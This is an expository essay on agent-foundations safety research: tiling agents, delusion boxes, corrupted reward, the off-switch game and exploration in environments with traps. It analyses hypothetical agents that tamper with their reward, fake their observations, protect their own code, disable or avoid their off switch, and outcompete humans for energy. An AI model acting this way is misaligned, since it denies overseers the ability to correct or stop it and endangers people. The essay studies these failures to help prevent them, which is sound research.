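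A proof about an idealised agent can help people understand a real system, though it does not certify that the system is safe. In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, Alex Altair says that he uses proofs to understand how systems behave and is not trying to build provably safe AI. Relaxing assumptions to find safety ideas depends on this more modest use of proofs.

### Changing the assumption behind a failure

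Together, the first three premises suggest a procedure in four steps:

1. Specify an agent completely.
2. Prove that it fails at something that matters.
3. Find the assumption that the proof uses.
4. Change that assumption and try to prove the failure again.

The last step is essential because a proof of failure may use an assumption that the failure does not depend on. Relaxing that assumption breaks the proof, but a different proof could still show that the altered agent fails. If the agent does still fail, the researcher has blamed the wrong assumption. Ruling this out requires a proof that the altered agent succeeds.

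Researchers have gone through these steps on the tiling-agents problem. An advanced AI might be able to rewrite itself or build a successor, and the problem is to describe the simplest agent that would approve a successor with the same goals. The goals would then repeat from one generation to the next, like tiles on a floor.

An agent can simulate its successor exactly only if the successor is weaker. Simulation also avoids the problem nobody understood, which was how an agent can draw general conclusions about its successor's reasoning, so studying it teaches us nothing about that problem. Weaker successors are also not the main concern. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015), which introduces one of the institute's papers, is about agents that improve themselves and may far surpass human intelligence.

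People already trust machines without predicting their every action. *Vingean reflection*, a reference article, gives the example of Deep Blue, whose programmers did not know what moves it would play against Kasparov. They had good reason to believe it would try to win because they knew how it searched. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff made this kind of trust a requirement, the Vingean principle.

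For the first step, suppose an agent acts only when it can prove, in a formal system $T$, that the action achieves its goal. Its successor will follow the same rule and use the same system. Write $G(a)$ for "action $a$ achieves the goal" and $\Box P$ for "$T$ proves $P$". Since the agent does not know which actions its successor will choose, it has to prove a general statement:

$$\text{for every action } a,\quad \Box G(a) \rightarrow G(a).$$

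In words, whatever the successor proves to be good is good. Anyone who trusts $T$ believes this, but Löb's theorem implies that $T$ cannot prove it. By the theorem, if $T$ proves $\Box P \rightarrow P$, then $T$ also proves $P$.

Suppose $b$ is a disastrous action, so $G(b)$ is false. If $T$ proved the general statement, it would prove the case $\Box G(b) \rightarrow G(b)$. By Löb's theorem it would also prove $G(b)$, so the agent would have a proof that the disaster achieves its goal. A system that proves only truths therefore cannot prove the general statement, and the agent cannot approve a successor that reasons as it does. It could approve one with a weaker formal system, but then each generation would need a weaker system than the last. *Tiling agents*, a short reference article, calls this inability to trust a successor the Löbian obstacle.

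The third step is to find the assumption behind the failure. The proof assumes that the agent refuses to act without a proof. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he did not show that a probabilistic agent would approve its successor.

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) tried to supply that result using agents that maximise expected utility. Their agents follow updateless decision theory, which tells an agent to take the action it would have wanted to commit to before it learned which situation it was in. In one version of the theory, the agent chooses its whole policy at once. Suppose that outcomes depend only on how the agent behaves, and not on how it came to behave that way. Then for any policy that involves self-modification, some policy without it does just as well, so the agent never strictly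 prefers to modify itself.

The proof takes only a few lines, and Demski and colleagues find the result unsatisfying. The agent chooses all its actions in advance with one calculation, so it never has to trust a later decision. The theorem has the same flaw as exact simulation.

They therefore turned to a version in which the agent chooses each action separately and is uncertain about its other choices. This uncertainty can lead the agent to a worse outcome. Suppose it presses a red or a green button, forgets which, and then chooses again, knowing that this is the second time. It receives \$10 for green both times, \$5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it believes with probability $p$ that its other choice is red, pressing red is worth $5p$ dollars and pressing green $10(1-p)$. It presses red whenever $p$ is above 2/3, although green both times would pay twice as much. An agent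 with this problem has a reason to rewrite itself, so any theorem about it has to rule such cases out.

At first Demski and colleagues ruled them out by assuming, in effect, that the agent's separate choices already fit together. They call this assumption bold and unjustifiable because it makes the agent trust itself without examining how it decides. Their main theorem uses more specific assumptions. The agent knows its own decision rule, but not which actions the rule will select. Each self-modification changes the agent's response to only one situation and cannot trigger further modifications. The agent also expects its later choice to do at least as well as the best available option, an assumption called Faith in Joint Argmax. Under these assumptions and two others, about fairness and coordination, the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

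The difficult assumption is Faith in Joint Argmax. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and admit that it almost violates the Vingean principle. *Tiling Without Omniscience*, a set of research notes, examines what happens if we weaken this assumption. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* allows the agent's estimate to be wrong by some amount and finds that the error carries through to the conclusion without growing. For example, an agent whose estimate is off by at most 0.01 never prefers a self-modification by more than 0.01. The obstacle disappears only if the error shrinks to zero for all self-modifications together as the agent learns, which the calculation does not guarantee.

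Changing the assumption removed the Löbian obstacle, but part of the original difficulty came back. The first agent could not show that its successor's proofs would be true, and the second has to assume that its later choices will be as good as possible. Both need to trust reasoning they have not yet done, which suggests that the problem does not come only from using formal logic. Someone may still find a proof that does not need the second agent's assumption.

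### How unbounded analysis goes wrong

Exact simulation and the short theorem about whole policies both simplify away the confusing part of a problem. A common warning sign is that the paper is too easy to write. Researchers can fix this by stating exactly what the simplification removed and requiring the next solution to include it, as Yudkowsky and Herreshoff did with the Vingean principle.

Researchers can also hide the confusing part in a term that they never define. Suppose we want AIXI to take account of the fact that it might drop an anvil on its own head. We could write the value of an action $a$ as

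$$Q(a) = \mathbb{E}[\text{reward} \mid a] + R(a),$$

where the first term is the ordinary calculation and $R(a)$ is the expected utility of everything the action does to the agent's own hardware. The equation looks like progress, but nobody has said how to calculate $R(a)$, and that was the whole problem.

One way to catch this is to try to write the program, even if only for an imaginary computer. Someone who believes that a chess program should choose the move with the highest "ideal goodness" can write code to draw the board and list the legal moves, but they will get stuck on the function that calculates goodness. Writing pseudocode reveals the same gap sooner.

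Working with idealised agents is a less reliable way to catch mistakes in terms that do have a definition. Hutter first described AIXI, which nobody can run, more than a decade before Leike showed that the usual formula does not always maximise expected reward. Researchers can reduce this risk by running small versions of a problem, but those studying tiling agents worked only on paper for roughly nine years before anyone tried this. Demski and colleagues describe their theorems as preliminary mathematical sketches.

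Some researchers doubt that experiments would help at this stage. Altair writes that if he ran one now, it would be because scientists are supposed to, not because he expected to learn anything. He looks for other sources of feedback on his ideas. One reader of his agenda worried that it would be hard to tell whether such work was making progress. Another replied that Albert Einstein first noticed something strange about light at 16 and needed about ten years to turn it into a theory. The reply is a fair defence of slow research, but Einstein's theory made predictions that physicists could test. Altair thinks theories of agency could make predictions too. Until they do, a researcher's sense of being less confused is weak evidence of progress.

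### Whether the conclusions carry over

The fourth premise needs separate evidence, because the first three could all be true even if we learned nothing from them about real AI systems. A researcher might specify an agent, prove that it fails, repair it and prove that the repair works, while companies build systems that satisfy none of the assumptions.

Muehlhauser and Hibbard give one reason to think results about AIXI will apply to future systems, which is that those systems will also have to explore and learn models of the world. That makes AIXI a better guide than a program whose designers supply the model, but a system could learn its own model and still choose actions quite differently from AIXI. Some researchers make the stronger claim that training pushes systems towards AIXI. If they are right, many of the results would carry over.

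Otherwise we have to ask which systems each result applies to. The Löbian obstacle applies to agents that act only on proof, so we can learn little from it about systems that never require proof. The wider problem of trusting a successor applies to more systems, but perhaps not to all. A commenter on *Seeking collaborators*, an appeal for help with tiling research, suggested that developers could keep the top level of the learning algorithm fixed and still produce a very powerful AI. If so, researchers could assume a fixed top level, which might make safety properties easier to prove. The assumption would hold only as long as the AI did not change that level.

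## Dropping the assumption that reward measures what designers want

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau dropped the assumption that AIXI cannot tamper with its reward signal, but kept its unlimited computing power and its way of planning.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau gave the agent a delusion box, their name for any mechanism that lets an agent rewrite its own inputs. The box sits between the agent and an inner environment, where the real task is. Each action has two parts: an ordinary action for the inner environment, and a program $d_t$ for the box to run. When the inner environment produces the observation $o^e_t$, the agent receives

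$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t).$$

At first the box passes observations on unchanged. Ring and Orseau compared four agents that choose actions much as AIXI does but have different utility functions.

| Agent | What it values | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward in its latest observation | Yes, to set its reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Observations which show that it has reached its goal | Yes, to fake those observations |
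| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Yes, to make its inputs predictable |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out as many possible environments as it can | Not consistently |

For the reinforcement-learning agent, the argument is a short calculation. Let $P$ be the probability the agent gives to having a box, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects if it has one and leaves it alone. Using the box is worth at least $P$. Leaving it alone is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, even if honest work would earn the maximum reward of 1 whenever there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box once

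$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

If $\bar r$ is 0.5, the threshold is two-thirds.

The goal-seeking agent will choose to fake its observations at an even lower probability of success. It can reach its goal only once, and the value of doing so halves with each step of delay. If honest work takes ten steps and faking the right observations takes three, the agent prefers faking when the probability that it works is above $2^{-7}$, or about 0.8%. This agent has no reward signal, so replacing reward with a utility function does not solve the problem if the function depends only on observations.

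The reinforcement-learning agent can overwrite only the reward in each observation, so it stays well informed about the world. The other two agents that use the box have to give up accurate observations, which Ring and Orseau consider closer to human drug use.

The knowledge-seeking agent learns most when an observation surprises it. It wrote the box's program, so it learns little from the box's output. Using the box would also hide the evidence it needs to distinguish between possible inner environments. Ring and Orseau argue this for a version of the agent that already knows its true environment when it plans, and expect the learning version to behave similarly. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) proves that for some ways of weighting the future, a knowledge-seeking agent explores optimally in the long run. But designers rarely want only exploration, and an agent that values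 nothing else has no reason to do a useful task.

Ring and Orseau then let the environment overwrite the agent's program. A reinforcement-learning agent with a box can give itself the maximum reward for as long as its program stays intact, so it only has to protect its program. They worked out a special case in which the only possible replacement is a "simpleton" program that always sets its reward to 0. In that case, the best policy for the reinforcement-learning agent is the same as for an agent that aims only to preserve its own code.

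### Value learners and model-based utility

Daniel Dewey reached a similar conclusion in 2011. As Muehlhauser and Hibbard recount, he argued that an agent that depends on people for its rewards will try to replace them with a mechanism that pays more reliably. He proposed value learners, agents that start out not knowing what they should value and learn it from evidence. In symbols, a value learner picks the action $a$ that maximises

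$$\sum_h P(h\mid a)\sum_U P(U\mid h)\,U(h).$$

Here $h$ is a possible future history, $U$ is a candidate utility function, and $P(U\mid h)$ is the designers' rule for how plausible $U$ is given $h$. AIXI's definition assumes that the reward signal already specifies the goal. A value learner can instead treat reward as evidence about the goal, and a good rule would give no weight to reward that the agent gave itself.

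The rule for updating the agent's beliefs about the reward function is hard to write. Suppose one candidate function rewards a clean house and another rewards silence, which is easier to provide. If the rule treats any note on the fridge as evidence, the agent gains by persuading somebody to write a note asking for silence. A consistent probability model prevents this if it treats people's preferences as fixed before the agent acts. Whatever the agent does, its average belief after seeing the evidence must then equal its present belief, so it cannot expect to push its beliefs towards the easier goal. A hand-written rule may not have this property.

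Bill Hibbard's design, from 2012, defines utility over the agent's model of the world. The agent first learns a model $\lambda$ of its environment, including things it cannot observe directly. It then values a history by what the model implies about the state of the world, $z$. In simplified form,

$$u(h)=\sum_z P(z\mid h,\lambda)\,u(z).$$

If the agent programs a delusion box to show it a clean floor, its history contains the instruction to the box as well as the picture. An accurate model therefore still implies that the floor is dirty, and the utility stays low. The same trick worked on the goal-seeking agent because its utility function did not take the agent's actions into account.

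Muehlhauser and Hibbard give three conditions for this to work. The agent must have a utility function instead of a reward, that function must refer to the agent's internal model, and the agent must know something about its environment in advance. The last condition makes the agent less general than AIXI, which starts with only its universal prior.

*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard's own account, accepts that the model must be accurate. It argues that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems than wireheading, like a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer. This is a fair reply about accuracy, but the designers also need to know which part of the model represents "the floor is clean" before they can write $u(z)$.

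### A corrupted reward channel

Value learners and model-based agents both need evidence they can trust. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, asked when an agent can recover the true reward from false readings. They gave up AIXI's general setting for a Markov decision process with finitely many states. Each state $s$ has a true reward $\dot R(s)$, and a corruption function $C_s$ turns it into the reward that the agent observes:

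$$\hat R(s) = C_s\big(\dot R(s)\big).$$

Reward can differ from what designers want because of mistakes as well as tampering. In one real case, an agent playing a boat-racing game circled a lagoon, hitting the same targets for points, and lost every race. In a hypothetical case, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then gives the maximum reading.

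By their no-free-lunch theorem, if any true reward function and any corruption function are possible, every policy's worst-case regret, measured in true reward, is at least half that of the worst policy. The proof pairs each world with a mirror image that produces the same observations. Suppose the robot observes reward 1 in the shower and 0 in the kitchen. These readings are correct in one world and both wrong in the other, where the kitchen is worth 1 and the shower 0. A robot that spends a fraction $f$ of its time in the shower earns $f$ per step in the first world and $1-f$ in the second. For any $f$, its regret is at least 0.5 per step in one of the two worlds, and the maximum possible regret is 1 per step.

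Everitt and colleagues then made the problem much easier by limiting the number of corrupt states, letting the agent move freely and stay in any state, and making high rewards common. Even so, they constructed cases in which a Bayesian agent's average regret per step approaches $1-1/n$, where $n$ is the number of states that might be corrupt, so with 100 such states the average loss approaches 0.99 out of a possible 1.

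An agent that maximises observed reward fails in this way. More surprisingly, so does an agent that treats observed reward only as evidence of true reward, as a value learner would. After visiting every state, it settles on the one that looks best. In some world with the same observed rewards, that state is corrupt and has the lowest true reward, and the agent never observes anything that would reveal its mistake. This is a worst-case result, so an agent whose prior happens to suit its world may still do well. But uncertainty about the true reward doesn't protect an agent without data that could reduce it.

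The remedy is to change the data the agent learns from. In standard reinforcement learning, an agent learns about the reward of a state only while it is in that state, so if the reward there is corrupt, the agent has no other evidence of the state's true value. Everitt and colleagues call feedback *decoupled* when an agent in one state can learn the reward of another. Such feedback can come from stories about human life, careful human evaluations of particular situations, or the actions of an expert whom the agent observes.

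Suppose there are two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one of them is corrupt. If both states report that the first is worth 0 and the second is worth 1, the report must be correct, because otherwise both states would be corrupt. An ordinary reinforcement learner receives only each state's report about itself. If the first state reports 0 and the second reports 1, the learner can rule out only the possibility that the first is worth 1 and the second is worth 0.

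In general, if at most $q$ states are corrupt, the agent can learn a state's true reward if it can observe that reward from a state known to be safe. It can also learn the reward by majority vote if it can observe it from more than $2q$ states. If the agent can learn the reward of every state in one of these ways, the average regret of the agent that maximises expected true reward falls to zero.

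The vote works because Everitt and colleagues assume that corruption depends on which state the agent is in when it receives a report. This assumption suits a faulty sensor, but not a human supervisor who always misjudges the same situation, since every report would then repeat the mistake. The theorem also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, so it can visit them all without getting permanently stuck.

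### The off-switch game

If an agent is uncertain about its goal, people's instructions, including an instruction to stop, are evidence about that goal. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game between a robot and a human. The robot is considering an action worth $U$ to the human. It wants to maximise $U$, but only the human knows its value. The robot can disable its off switch and act, which yields $U$; switch itself off, which yields 0; or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

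Suppose the robot believes that $U$ is 10 with probability 3/4 and −20 with probability 1/4. Acting at once is worth

$$\tfrac34\times 10-\tfrac14\times 20 = 2.5.$$

A rational human will allow the action when it is worth 10 and stop it when it is worth −20. Waiting is therefore worth $\tfrac34\times 10 = 7.5$, so the robot gains 5 by leaving its switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

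If the human makes the wrong choice with probability $e$, waiting is worth $7.5-12.5e$, so the robot should wait only if $e$ is below 40%. If the robot becomes 99% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth $9.9-10.1e$. An error rate of 2% is then enough to make it disable the switch, and if it is certain that the action is good, any error rate above zero is enough.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also give a general formula for a robot whose belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The advantage of waiting is

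$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{d\pi}{dU}\right]-|\mu|\Pr(C),$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the human allows an action worth $U$, and $C$ is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how strongly her choices respond to $U$. The second is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random. If her choices have nothing to do with $U$, the first term is zero and the robot has no reason to wait. For example, a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

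Designers cannot simply make the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot that has no idea what people want is of little use. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra caution reduced that value more when the robot had more actions to choose from. The human is also the robot's only source of information in the model. The researchers acknowledge that a robot with another source might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide what to do.

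Later work has made the human less ideal. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human communicates her preferences to the robot, which uses them to estimate her utilities. When she is only boundedly rational, the robot will refrain from disabling its off-switch only if it is uncertain about those utilities.

### When deference fails

The off-switch game, which belongs to the wider framework of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), assumes that the robot's beliefs about $U$ are sound, though it may be unsure of $U$. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) drops that assumption by supposing that a programmer has made a sign error.

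In his example, a safe action is worth 1 to the human. A risky action is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, and only she knows which, so a correctly programmed robot has good reason to listen to her. But there is a 10% chance that the robot has the sign error and believes the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever she recommends.

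The faulty robot causes a loss of 50 in 5% of cases, which contributes −2.5 to the expected value. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the human's expected value is negative whatever she does. Adding a shutdown button doesn't help, because the robot is still uncertain between only two possibilities, and ignoring her is the better choice in either case.

In one of Carey's repairs, the designers hard-code the robot to obey the button, so the human can recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the robot ignores her. She gets 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, so her expected value is 0.9. But if the robot can take a route on which nobody can press the button, the faulty robot takes it and the expected value is negative again.

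The designers could give the robot as much reward for shutting down as it would have expected from continuing. This works if avoiding the button would reduce the robot's reward, but the robot will avoid it for even a trivial gain, perhaps because the button's parts are useful for something else. A large fixed reward for shutting down creates a different problem, since a working robot would then shut down too.

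Carey rejects the defence that the robot in the off-switch game should have allowed for a sign error. He argues that it would have to be uncertain about everything that might matter, and that nobody can carry out exact Bayesian reasoning over so many possibilities. Because people want an off switch for cases where the rest of the design has gone wrong, he would rather rely on one small module that engineers can verify than on an error-free prior. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also avoids relying on uncertainty alone. It specifies a small set of utility functions and shows that they guarantee corrigibility in an adapted off-switch game where the players may not see the whole situation.

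### Why an advanced agent would intervene in its reward

Ring and Orseau assumed that their agents already believed a delusion box was likely to exist. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would find or build one, because its data can never show whether the reward is information about what matters or is itself what matters.

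Suppose a screen shows a score for how well things are going, and a camera reads the screen and passes the number to the agent as its reward. The agent's goal could be whatever the score measures, or it could be the number the camera reads. Both hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen. The agent could test which is right by holding a card with a "1" on it in front of the camera, and the reward would then match the card, not the score on the screen.

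The argument rests on six assumptions:

1. The agent generates hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person does. It will therefore think of both hypotheses, as we just did.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning and acts on them rationally. AIXI does so by construction, but an agent that never plans experiments would not.
3. It has no strong built-in bias towards the hypothesis that the designers intended. The intended hypothesis is not obviously simpler, since the number in the camera is easier to describe than human satisfaction.
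4. Testing the hypotheses is cheap whichever is true. A moment with the card costs little, unless the agent fears that tampering could bring some permanent loss.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough kinds of action available can probably manage it. The agent might be confined to a chessboard, but not if it can send messages to people.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable one in any game that it is possible to win. People who try to restore the original signal would be the less capable player.

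The first four assumptions lead to the experiment, even without extreme numbers. The test has the same form as in the earlier two-hypothesis example, where the agent tried action $b$ if it gave the favourable hypothesis a weight above 1/11. With a discount factor of 0.99 instead of 0.9, a weight of about 1% is enough.

The last two make tampering dangerous to people. Once the agent receives the maximum reward at every step, it can gain only by making an interruption less likely. More energy and defences always help a little, and nothing in its goal limits how much it should take. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes the outcome as a competition for energy that leaves people with none to grow food.

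Designers can avoid the conclusion by building an agent that violates one of the assumptions. Cohen and colleagues discuss short planning horizons, imitation of people, risk aversion and other approaches, and raise concerns about each. In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen assigns a probability to each assumption and puts the chance of existential catastrophe above 35%.

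The third assumption, about what the agent has come to treat as its goal, seems the most open to dispute. Critics argue that for a trained system, reward is only a training signal. The argument that relies on this assumption is more secure for AIXI, which maximises its reward by definition and does not need to conclude that reward is its goal.

### General utility functions for AIXI

Hibbard's agent and the knowledge-seeking agent both replace AIXI's reward with some other utility. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) developed a general theory that covers both. Their agent assigns a utility $u$ to each complete history of actions and percepts, and maximises expected utility.

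They require $u$ to be continuous, which roughly means that events in the distant future make little difference to it. Without this condition there may be no best policy. Suppose an agent can press a button once, and receives $1-1/t$ if it presses at step $t$. It should press eventually, but it would always do better to wait one more step.

The hypotheses that stop printing pose a harder problem, because they leave some of the probability of the next percept missing. With a reward signal, researchers could interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies and collects no more reward. With a general utility function, they have to assign a utility to a history that breaks off. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that a program that stops printing represents death. It may have nothing further to predict, in which case the missing probability represents ignorance.

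To treat it as ignorance, they replace the incomplete distribution $\nu$ with a credal set, a set of probability distributions that the agent does not choose between. This set, the core of $\nu$, contains every distribution that assigns each event at least the probability that $\nu$ does. The missing probability can go to any continuation of the history. They then calculate expected utility with the Choquet integral, which for non-negative utilities is

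$$\oint u\,d\nu=\int_0^\infty \nu(u\ge b)\,db = \min_{p\,\in\,\mathrm{Core}(\nu)}\int u\,dp .$$

The middle expression adds up, over every level $b$, the probability that utility is at least $b$. Missing probability counts towards a level only if every possible continuation would reach it. The agent therefore evaluates each policy as if the missing probability went to the worst continuation, and picks the policy with the highest value.

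Their "perilous" environment shows how much the interpretation matters. Action 1 gives reward 1. Action 2 gives reward 2, but each time it is taken, the interaction ends with probability 1/2 before the reward arrives. The reward at step $t$ has weight $2^{-t}$, so the weights sum to 1. The table compares the two readings with a third option, which rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1.

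| Treatment of the missing probability | Always action 1 | Always action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, with no further reward | 1 | 2/3 |
| Ignorance, with the worst continuation | 1 | 4/3 |
| Rescaling | 1 | 2 |

An agent that fears death chooses action 1, but the pessimist chooses action 2. The lowest reward in this environment is 1, so the pessimist counts on getting at least 1 at every step. It also gets an extra 1 for each step the interaction continues, which is worth $\tfrac14+\tfrac1{16}+\cdots=\tfrac13$. If a reward of 0 were possible, the worst continuation would be as bad as death and the pessimist would also choose action 1. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the two readings agree whenever rewards are non-negative and include 0, so standard AIXI with such rewards is already pessimistic in this sense. A pessimist's caution depends on the worst outcome it considers possible, and Ebtekar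 and Cohen's Golden Handcuffs agent makes use of this.

When rewards are negative, the readings differ in the opposite direction. If every step gives the agent a reward of −1, the agent seeks death because it ends the negative rewards. The pessimist expects them to continue, so it has no such motive.

Pessimism also makes the value easier to compute. A quantity is lower semicomputable if a program can produce rising estimates that converge to it, though nobody can tell how close the latest estimate is. AIXI's mixture of hypotheses has this property because running the programs longer can only increase the probability of a history. Under the pessimistic reading, each increase moves probability from the worst continuation to one at least as good, so the estimated value can only rise. If we read missing probability as death and rewards can be negative, the estimate can fall because probability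 may move from death to something worse. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the pessimistic value is lower semicomputable if $u$ is both continuous and lower semicomputable, and that the value under the death reading may not be.

The practical gain is small, since the best existing result on approximating AIXI needs only a weaker property. Easier computation also doesn't show that an agent should be pessimistic. Wyeth and Hutter say that treating missing probability as ignorance does not by itself justify assuming the worst. Their theory also covers the goal-seeking agent that used the delusion box, so designers still have to choose the right utility function. In *AIXI with general utility functions*, a post introducing the paper, Wyeth writes that he does not imagine a safe and useful utility function will be easy to write down.

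## Dropping the assumption that mistakes can be undone

An agent with a well-chosen utility function still has to learn how its world works, and it could ruin itself or its surroundings while learning. Textbook reinforcement learning excludes this danger by assuming ergodicity, which means the agent can recover from any mistake and loses only time.

Researchers have a good reason to assume that mistakes can be undone. In an ergodic environment, where an agent can always recover from its mistakes, it can try everything, learn what works and keep its total regret growing more slowly than the number of steps. This guarantee does not hold in general once traps are possible, as Hutter's heaven and hell environments show. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) points out that an algorithm designed for Gaussian (bell-shaped)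 noise often does only slightly worse on real noise. Assuming that mistakes are reversible is more dangerous, because an algorithm that disregards catastrophes can fail catastrophically. AIXI Labs, a new safety research organisation that studies variants of AIXI, argues that textbook reinforcement learning therefore misses the central question of how an agent generalises around traps.

### Exploring too little

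Researchers who allow traps can ask for a weaker guarantee. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment $\nu$, its value approaches the best value still possible from its present position:

$$V^*_\nu(h_{<t})-V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t})\to 0 \quad\text{with probability 1.}$$

This is a lenient standard. An agent that has fallen into a trap meets it easily, because nothing it could do from there would help.

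Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that AIXI does not meet even this standard, and the dogmatic prior in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* shows how badly it can fail. This prior puts all but about $\varepsilon$ of its weight on the threat that departing from a particular policy will bring zero reward for ever. AIXI then expects less than $\varepsilon$ from departing, so it follows the policy for as long as it expects more than $\varepsilon$ from doing so. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, AIXI will follow even a policy from which it expects a reward just above 0.01.

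An agent can also stop exploring without such a hostile prior. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which one action always pays 0.5. Another pays 0 until some unknown step $i$ and 1 from then on. The agent gives a weight of 1/2 to the possibility that this action never pays, and a weight of $\frac{1}{2(i+1)(i+2)}$ to each possible $i$. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the uncertain action at step 0 is worth 0.5875, so the agent should explore early on. Suppose it tries again at step 100 and gets nothing. The probability that the action will ever pay is now 1/103, and another attempt is worth at most

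$$\tfrac{102}{103}\times 0.45+\tfrac{1}{103}\times 1\approx 0.455 .$$

The agent settles for 0.5. If the action starts to pay at step 200, the agent never finds out.

### Exploring too much

Designers can restore the guarantee by making the agent explore more. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one environment at random from its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were the true one, then draws again. Two other designs, BayesExp and Inq, act as a knowledge-seeking agent would whenever they expect to learn enough by exploring.

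Cohen and colleagues proved that guaranteeing an agent will do well in every computable environment is dangerous. Suppose the agent has pressed a sequence of buttons five times, with poor results. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen but gives the maximum reward for ever after the sixth attempt. The agent would do badly in that environment for ever if it never made that attempt, so the guarantee requires it to try again. The same reasoning applies to every later attempt, so in any situation that keeps recurring, the agent tries every computable plan infinitely often.

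Now suppose that one of these plans has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time. The chance of surviving $n$ attempts is at most $0.99^n$, which falls below 1% by 500 attempts and approaches zero as $n$ grows. So something the agent tries will destroy it, unless it loses access to everything that could. Cohen and colleagues call this loss of access incapacitation. A real-world agent that could not find any way to destroy itself would have lost most of its ability to act, like a patient whose carers cannot let them have a pen.

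The theorem covers any event, not only destruction. With probability 1, the event either happens or becomes inaccessible. The theorem assumes that the true environment does not offer near-maximal reward forever, because an agent that already had this could ignore the prospect of something better. The known asymptotically optimal agents try everything even without that assumption.

This result concerns unlimited time and doesn't establish when the disaster would happen. It also depends on requiring the agent to succeed in every computable environment, so the proof would not apply if a designer could safely rule out the environment with the magical sixth attempt. But to rule out every false promise of this kind, the designer would already need to know a great deal about which untried actions are pointless. One author recalls wondering as a child whether he would be able to fly if he jumped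 from high enough. He thought it very unlikely and was bothered that he could never settle the question, whereas an asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to find out.

When mistakes can't be undone, AIXI's tendency to stop exploring makes sense only if its prior happens to be right about what is dangerous. Exploring more does not help an agent tell a trap from an opportunity before it has tried both. If the agent can assume nothing about its environment, that information has to come from someone else.

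### Handing exploration to a mentor

Children face the same problem, and Cohen and colleagues note that parents solve it by keeping the child's surroundings close to ergodic, so that the child can recover from almost any mistake. Parents can accept the risk of a broken arm but not a broken neck. By the time they step back, the child should know enough to judge which unfamiliar things are too dangerous to investigate.

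The agent Mentee explores only by deferring to a mentor, who then chooses its actions. It is more likely to defer when it expects to learn a lot from watching the mentor. In the long run, its value is at least as high as the mentor's, and the probability that it defers falls to zero. This guarantee is weaker than asymptotic optimality, since the mentor's policy may be far from optimal.

Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on a 10-by-10 grid. Some squares held dispensers that often gave a reward of 1, and about a fifth held traps that gave −30 on every step after an agent entered one. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee received more reward on average than its mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It deferred to the mentor on about 6.7% of steps. The experiment illustrates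 the theory but is not a demanding test of it, because the mentor knew exactly what the agent needed to learn.

Mentee is safe only while it explores, because when it acts for itself, it maximises expected reward as AIXI does. In the version of the two-hypothesis example where one use of action $b$ may bring a reward of 0 for ever, Mentee would still take $b$ unless the mentor's behaviour had changed its beliefs.

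### A pessimist that respects precedent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, made the agent's own choices cautious as well. Their agent ranks its hypotheses by probability and keeps the most probable ones until their combined weight exceeds a fixed level $\beta$. It then follows the policy with the best worst case among the hypotheses in this set, $\mathcal{M}^\beta_t$:

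$$\pi^\beta_t=\arg\max_\pi\ \min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}^\beta_t} V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t}).$$

With $\beta = 0.95$, the agent in the example keeps both hypotheses. The worst case is 0.5 for $a$ and 0 for $b$, so it chooses $a$. With $\beta = 0.7$, it keeps only the favourable hypothesis, which has a weight of 3/4, and chooses $b$. A mildly pessimistic agent can therefore ignore a danger that AIXI would have taken into account.

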